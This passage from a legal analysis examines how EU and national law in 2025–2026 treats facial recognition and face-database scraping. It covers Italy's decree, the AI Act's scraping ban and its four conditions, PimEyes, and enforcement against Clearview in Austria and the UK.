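The committee returned to the draft the next week and asked that a "competent magistrate" authorise real-time use. Opposition members walked out before the vote, Cinelli reported in *IA, riconoscimento facciale, la Camera* (2026). The cabinet approved an amended decree on 4 August. It kept the basic scheme but added a check by both a prosecutor and a judge and gave the privacy regulator a stronger role, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026). The decree also rules out a permanent biometric archive and requires police to delete images after seven days, il Giornale reported in *Via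 libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026).

The rule against a permanent archive addresses part of the opposition's complaint. It may also have helped Italy avoid a second legal problem, because the EU scraping ban covers face databases that an AI system builds from CCTV footage. But live recognition still measures the face of everyone who passes, no matter how quickly police delete the images.

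Austria, by contrast, formally stated before the member states' final vote that these exceptions were "too far-reaching" and did not fit its understanding of proportionate interference with rights. The German parliament held a hearing on a complete national ban on RBI, although the German government later planned to let police search for faces on the internet. EDRi saw both countries as promising places to campaign for full bans. The Act lets member states differ in this way, so the protection that the European Parliament had wanted for the whole Union now depends on which country a person is in.

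### The delay of the high-risk rules

While Italy was debating its decree, the EU postponed part of the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as law enforcement and biometrics from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards that companies need to prove compliance were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*.

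This delay covers the conditions on post RBI, which are in Article 26. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, postpones the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, and Article 26 is in the third. The *Article 26* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives its starting date as 2 December 2027. The delay does not affect the limits on real-time RBI or the scraping ban, which are both in Article 5.

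Some police forces may have even longer to comply. Under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Because the starting date has moved, the exemption also covers systems that police begin to use before December 2027. A force that buys post RBI software in 2027 could therefore use it for more than two years before Article 26 requires it to seek authorisation within 48 hours or report its searches each year. Until then, limits on its use would have to come from the Law Enforcement Directive and national law.

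## What the ban covers and how it has been enforced, 2025 to 2026

The scraping ban is one clause long, and its effect depends on how regulators and courts read it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) came out two days after the ban took effect. They are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. National regulators still rely on them, and *Prohibited practices*, the public summary by Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, follows them closely.

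### The four conditions

Article 5(1)(e) is directed at AI systems that "create or expand" a face database "through the untargeted scraping of facial images". Recital 43 justifies the ban much as the Parliament's text of 2023 did, by the threat to privacy and other rights. The Commission divides the clause into four conditions, and the ban applies only to a practice that meets them all:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
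2. The purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database.
3. AI tools fill the database by untargeted scraping.
4. The pictures come from the internet or from CCTV footage.

The Commission defines a database as any collection of data that a computer can search quickly. The database may be temporary or stored in several places, and it may have other purposes as long as it can also be used for facial recognition.

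Scraping counts as targeted if the tool looks only for particular people or a group defined beforehand, such as victims whose pictures human traffickers post online. Obeying robots.txt, the file that lists which pages of a website crawlers should avoid, does not make scraping targeted. A company also cannot scrape one group after another until it has collected nearly everybody's face. The Commission adds that people do not agree to appear in a face database by posting their own photos on social media.

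The requirement for AI tools may leave a loophole, because the Commission considers the ban inapplicable if no AI system takes part in the scraping. A company could copy pictures with an ordinary program, measure the faces afterwards, and argue that it used AI only after the scraping. This argument is weak if the crawler itself picks out pictures with faces, since that normally takes AI. A court could also treat the crawler and the face software as one system that creates a database "through" scraping. But the Commission wants regulators to interpret the Act's bans narrowly, because breaking them carries the highest fines, up to €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

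### A crawler, a police search and an image generator

| Condition | Crawler like Clearview's | Police collecting online pictures of one suspect | Company scraping faces to train an image generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system marketed, put into service or used | Yes | Yes, if the police use AI | Yes |
| Facial recognition database | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Untargeted scraping | Yes | No | Yes |
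| Pictures from the internet or CCTV | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the ban apply? | Yes, if the company comes under the Act | No | No |

The crawler is the easiest case, because the Commission's own example is an unnamed company that uses one to scrape faces from sites such as Facebook, YouTube and the American payment app Venmo. The example matches the CNIL's account of Clearview almost step by step. The Commission wrote it after the Act had passed, so it is weak evidence of why MEPs proposed the ban, but it suggests that the officials who explained the ban had Clearview in mind.

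Police who gather pictures of one robbery suspect are scraping in a targeted way. The Commission also considers it targeted when a system receives a picture of someone and searches the internet for that face, and it doubts that the matches would form a "database". Police still need a legal basis under the Law Enforcement Directive. If they copied everyone's pictures, the scraping would be untargeted even if they were looking for one suspect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the ban has no exception for police.

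The image generator falls outside the ban because it produces faces of fictitious people and does not recognise real ones. Its developer may still breach the GDPR or copyright law. The Commission's reasoning is a little inconsistent, since it applies the ban to any database that *can* be used for recognition but exempts training collections in which nobody is identified. Someone could add face templates to a well-organised training collection and search it, and it would make little sense to keep exempting the collection after that.

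### Searching a database that already exists

The ban covers building or expanding a database. According to the Commission, a database that dates from before February 2025 and no longer grows through AI scraping only has to comply with data protection law. The Future of Privacy Forum sees a possible gap, because police could keep searching an old database that would now be illegal to build. The ban on police use of private databases would have closed this gap, but it was missing from the Parliament's 2023 text.

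Clearview could not rely on this exemption for its whole collection, because the collection is still growing. The company claimed to have more than 60 billion photos by October 2025, according to noyb, the Austrian privacy group that complained about Clearview in 2021. That is about twice the figure in the Dutch decision of May 2024. If the Act applies to Clearview, any faces it has scraped since 2 February 2025 count as expansion of the database.

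It is less clear whether a European officer who searches Clearview today breaks the ban. The clause also forbids the *use* of AI systems that expand such databases, and the Commission reads "use" broadly. If Clearview's crawler and search engine are a single AI system, the officer is using a system that expands a database by untargeted scraping. However, the Commission also says the ban is aimed at creating and expanding databases, and other rules govern identification. On that view, the officer uses only the search engine and does not break this ban. The second reading fits the guidelines better, though a court could reject it.

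Older law narrows the gap in practice. The Swedish and Belgian findings against police use of Clearview were based on data protection law, not the AI Act. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that untargeted scraping could meet the Law Enforcement Directive's strict necessity test, but leaves open whether police in the EU may use a database created outside the EU.

### Scraping Europeans' faces for American police

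Clearview says it has no customers in the EU. The Act's territorial scope is therefore a bigger obstacle than any of the four conditions. As adopted in 2024, Article 2, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, could apply the ban to such a business in three ways:

- A provider, wherever it is based, places an AI system on the EU market or puts it into service in the EU.
- An organisation located in the EU uses the system.
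- A provider or user outside the EU produces output that someone uses in the EU.

Suppose Clearview copies a photo of a woman in Lyon from a French website, and a sheriff's deputy in Florida later searches for her face. None of the three tests is met, because Clearview has offered nothing on the EU market and both the deputy and the list of matches are in Florida.

It is doubtful whether the Lyon woman's location alone would bring Clearview under the ban. Article 2 says the Act also applies to affected people located in the EU, so she could argue that the ban protects her. But Article 2 deals with foreign providers and users separately, in the three tests above.

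The Act might apply if the deputy sent the match to the French police and they acted on it, because the output would then be used in the EU. But the Act exempts foreign public authorities that cooperate with European police under agreements with adequate safeguards. The Commission thinks this exemption may extend to private companies that those authorities entrust with particular tasks. The French police would still be responsible for using the result lawfully.

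The Act would apply more straightforwardly if Clearview sold to customers in Europe. The Commission considers a system to be on the EU market once a company offers online access to it in a member state, even free of charge. So free trials like the one the Swedish police officers used would now bring Clearview under the Act. The Act also covers Europol, where Belgian investigators first tried the app.

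The GDPR, by contrast, protects the woman in Lyon if Clearview's processing is related to monitoring people's behaviour in the EU, as the CNIL found it was. The difference comes from the purpose of the two laws. The EU adopted the scraping ban under its power to regulate the internal market, and the Act works much like product safety law, which deals with what companies sell and people use in Europe. The ban probably adds almost nothing to the GDPR for Clearview's declared business of serving police outside Europe, but it makes a return to the European market much riskier.

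### PimEyes and the German regulator

No authority is publicly known to have applied the scraping ban to anyone by early December 2026. In Germany, no authority could do so for well over a year. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act. Köver (2026) reported in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, for the news site netzpolitik.org, that Germany designated the Bundesnetzagentur, its regulator for telecoms and energy networks, only in the summer of 2026.

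The face search engine PimEyes stayed on sale throughout. Anyone can upload a photo, tick a few boxes and within seconds see similar faces from across the web, with links to where they appear. A subscription at €32.90 a month lets German users search for up to 75 faces a day. PimEyes now belongs to a Georgian businessman.

Köver thinks the ban fits PimEyes very well. It is easier to apply to PimEyes than to Clearview, because PimEyes sells subscriptions to people in Germany and has therefore placed its system on the EU market, wherever its owner lives.

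Köver describes PimEyes as a service that compares an uploaded face with templates of billions of faces it has already found and measured. That earlier collection was probably untargeted, although PimEyes could still argue that it only looks for one face at a time, which the Commission calls targeted. Belgium's police data watchdog also distinguished the user's targeted search from the earlier collection in its Clearview inquiry.

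PimEyes might also claim that its database is older than the ban. A regulator would then have to establish whether the company has added faces since February 2025, and could begin by checking whether searches return photos first published after that date. If they do, the regulator would need to find out how the company added them.

The Bundesnetzagentur can demand information from the company and open an investigation without a complaint. It told Köver it had received one complaint about PimEyes but would not comment on planned or current proceedings, so it may already be investigating. As an example of the banned practice, its summary of the Act describes a tool that indiscriminately takes faces from social media to build a database of several billion images.

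A German case could affect other countries. If a case crosses borders, the national authority must inform the Commission and its counterparts in other member states, and the Commission can decide whether the system is a prohibited practice. This procedure is meant to produce the same answer in every member state, whereas in the GDPR cases against Clearview each authority could rule only for its own territory.

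In 2026 the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers, announced a lawsuit against Hamburg's data protection authority under the slogan that Germany should no longer tolerate biometric mass surveillance. Köver quotes its warning that such search engines invite stalking and intimidation, without the knowledge or consent of the people in the pictures. The authority enforces the GDPR, so the case probably concerns that older law and is unlikely to test the scraping ban directly.

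### German plans for police searches

The German government wants to let police search for faces on the internet, and Köver accuses it of trying to get around the ban. The legal dispute over any such plan will probably be about whether police can search the web for a face without someone first building a database.

Supporters can reasonably argue from the guidelines that the search is targeted, because police would start with a picture of one suspect. The Commission itself also doubts that the resulting matches are a database. Their argument would fit well if an officer compared the picture with photos on the suspect's friends' accounts.

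A search of the whole web is harder to defend because a usable service needs face templates prepared in advance, mostly of people who are not under suspicion. Websites do not index the faces in their pictures, so software has to obtain billions of pictures and measure the faces in them to find one person. Repeating that work for every suspect would be impractical. Deleting the templates after each search might not help, because the Commission counts temporary databases as well.

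Police could pay a company that already has an index instead of building one themselves. Whether the ban allows this depends on whether searching such a database counts as using the system that expands it, which is unsettled. Data protection law would apply either way, and the Commission's position is that it provides no legal basis for building up face databases by untargeted scraping. The argument for the German plan is therefore strongest for small searches of selected pages and weakest for the kind of search that PimEyes and Clearview offer.

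### Clearview's fines and the criminal complaint

Clearview's European fines, which noyb rounds to €100 million, were still uncollected in October 2025. noyb said that the company was ignoring the EU decisions and had not challenged them, and that the authorities had found no way to enforce the fines or the bans. No payment has become public since.

Austria had not fined Clearview AI. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) records that the Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to erase the complainant's data and appoint a representative in the EU. The GDPR also lets member states create criminal penalties for breaches, and Austria has done so for certain violations in section 63 of its Data Protection Act.

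noyb used that provision to file a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers on 28 October 2025, a date that Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) confirms. Its founder, Max Schrems, remarked that Europe runs cross-border criminal procedures even "for stolen bikes". If prosecutors take up the case and win, executives could be personally liable and even go to prison. They would be most exposed if they travelled to Europe.

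noyb's criminal complaint is a more credible threat than another fine, because a manager can be arrested at a European airport, while the company's money stays in America. But a complaint only asks prosecutors to act, and they would have to prove that particular people committed a crime. noyb did not cite the scraping ban when it announced the complaint, although the ban had been in force for almost nine months.

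### The British case

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has fought its fine in court. The Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, fined the company more than £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. In 2023 a tribunal held that the Commissioner had no jurisdiction to do either. The Upper Tribunal partly reversed that decision on 6 October 2025, and Clearview appealed (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

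The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. It concerns the territorial scope of both the EU's GDPR and the British version, according to *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal* (Crane, 2026), a notice from the barristers' chambers that represents both sides. The judges cannot bind EU authorities, but they are considering the same monitoring test the CNIL applied.

To win, Clearview must persuade the judges that it does not itself monitor anyone's behaviour. It must also persuade them either that its processing is not "related to" monitoring by its customers, or that the law does not apply because those customers are foreign states carrying out police or national security work.

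Privacy International, which is intervening on the regulator's side, answers that only states can claim protection as states and that a private company does not gain it by serving them. Rijo bases his account of the arguments on the group's submission, so it may not present Clearview's case fully. Clearview's position makes some sense, since British regulators should not supervise how an American police force investigates crime. But the regulator's order was against the company that collected the faces, and Privacy International says Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities.

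For Clearview, the deletion order may matter more than the fine. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company argued such an order could end its business. That is plausible if the company really cannot tell which of its billions of pictures show people in Britain. No judgment was publicly known by early December 2026. Even if Clearview loses, the regulator will have to enforce any fine or order against a company in the United States.
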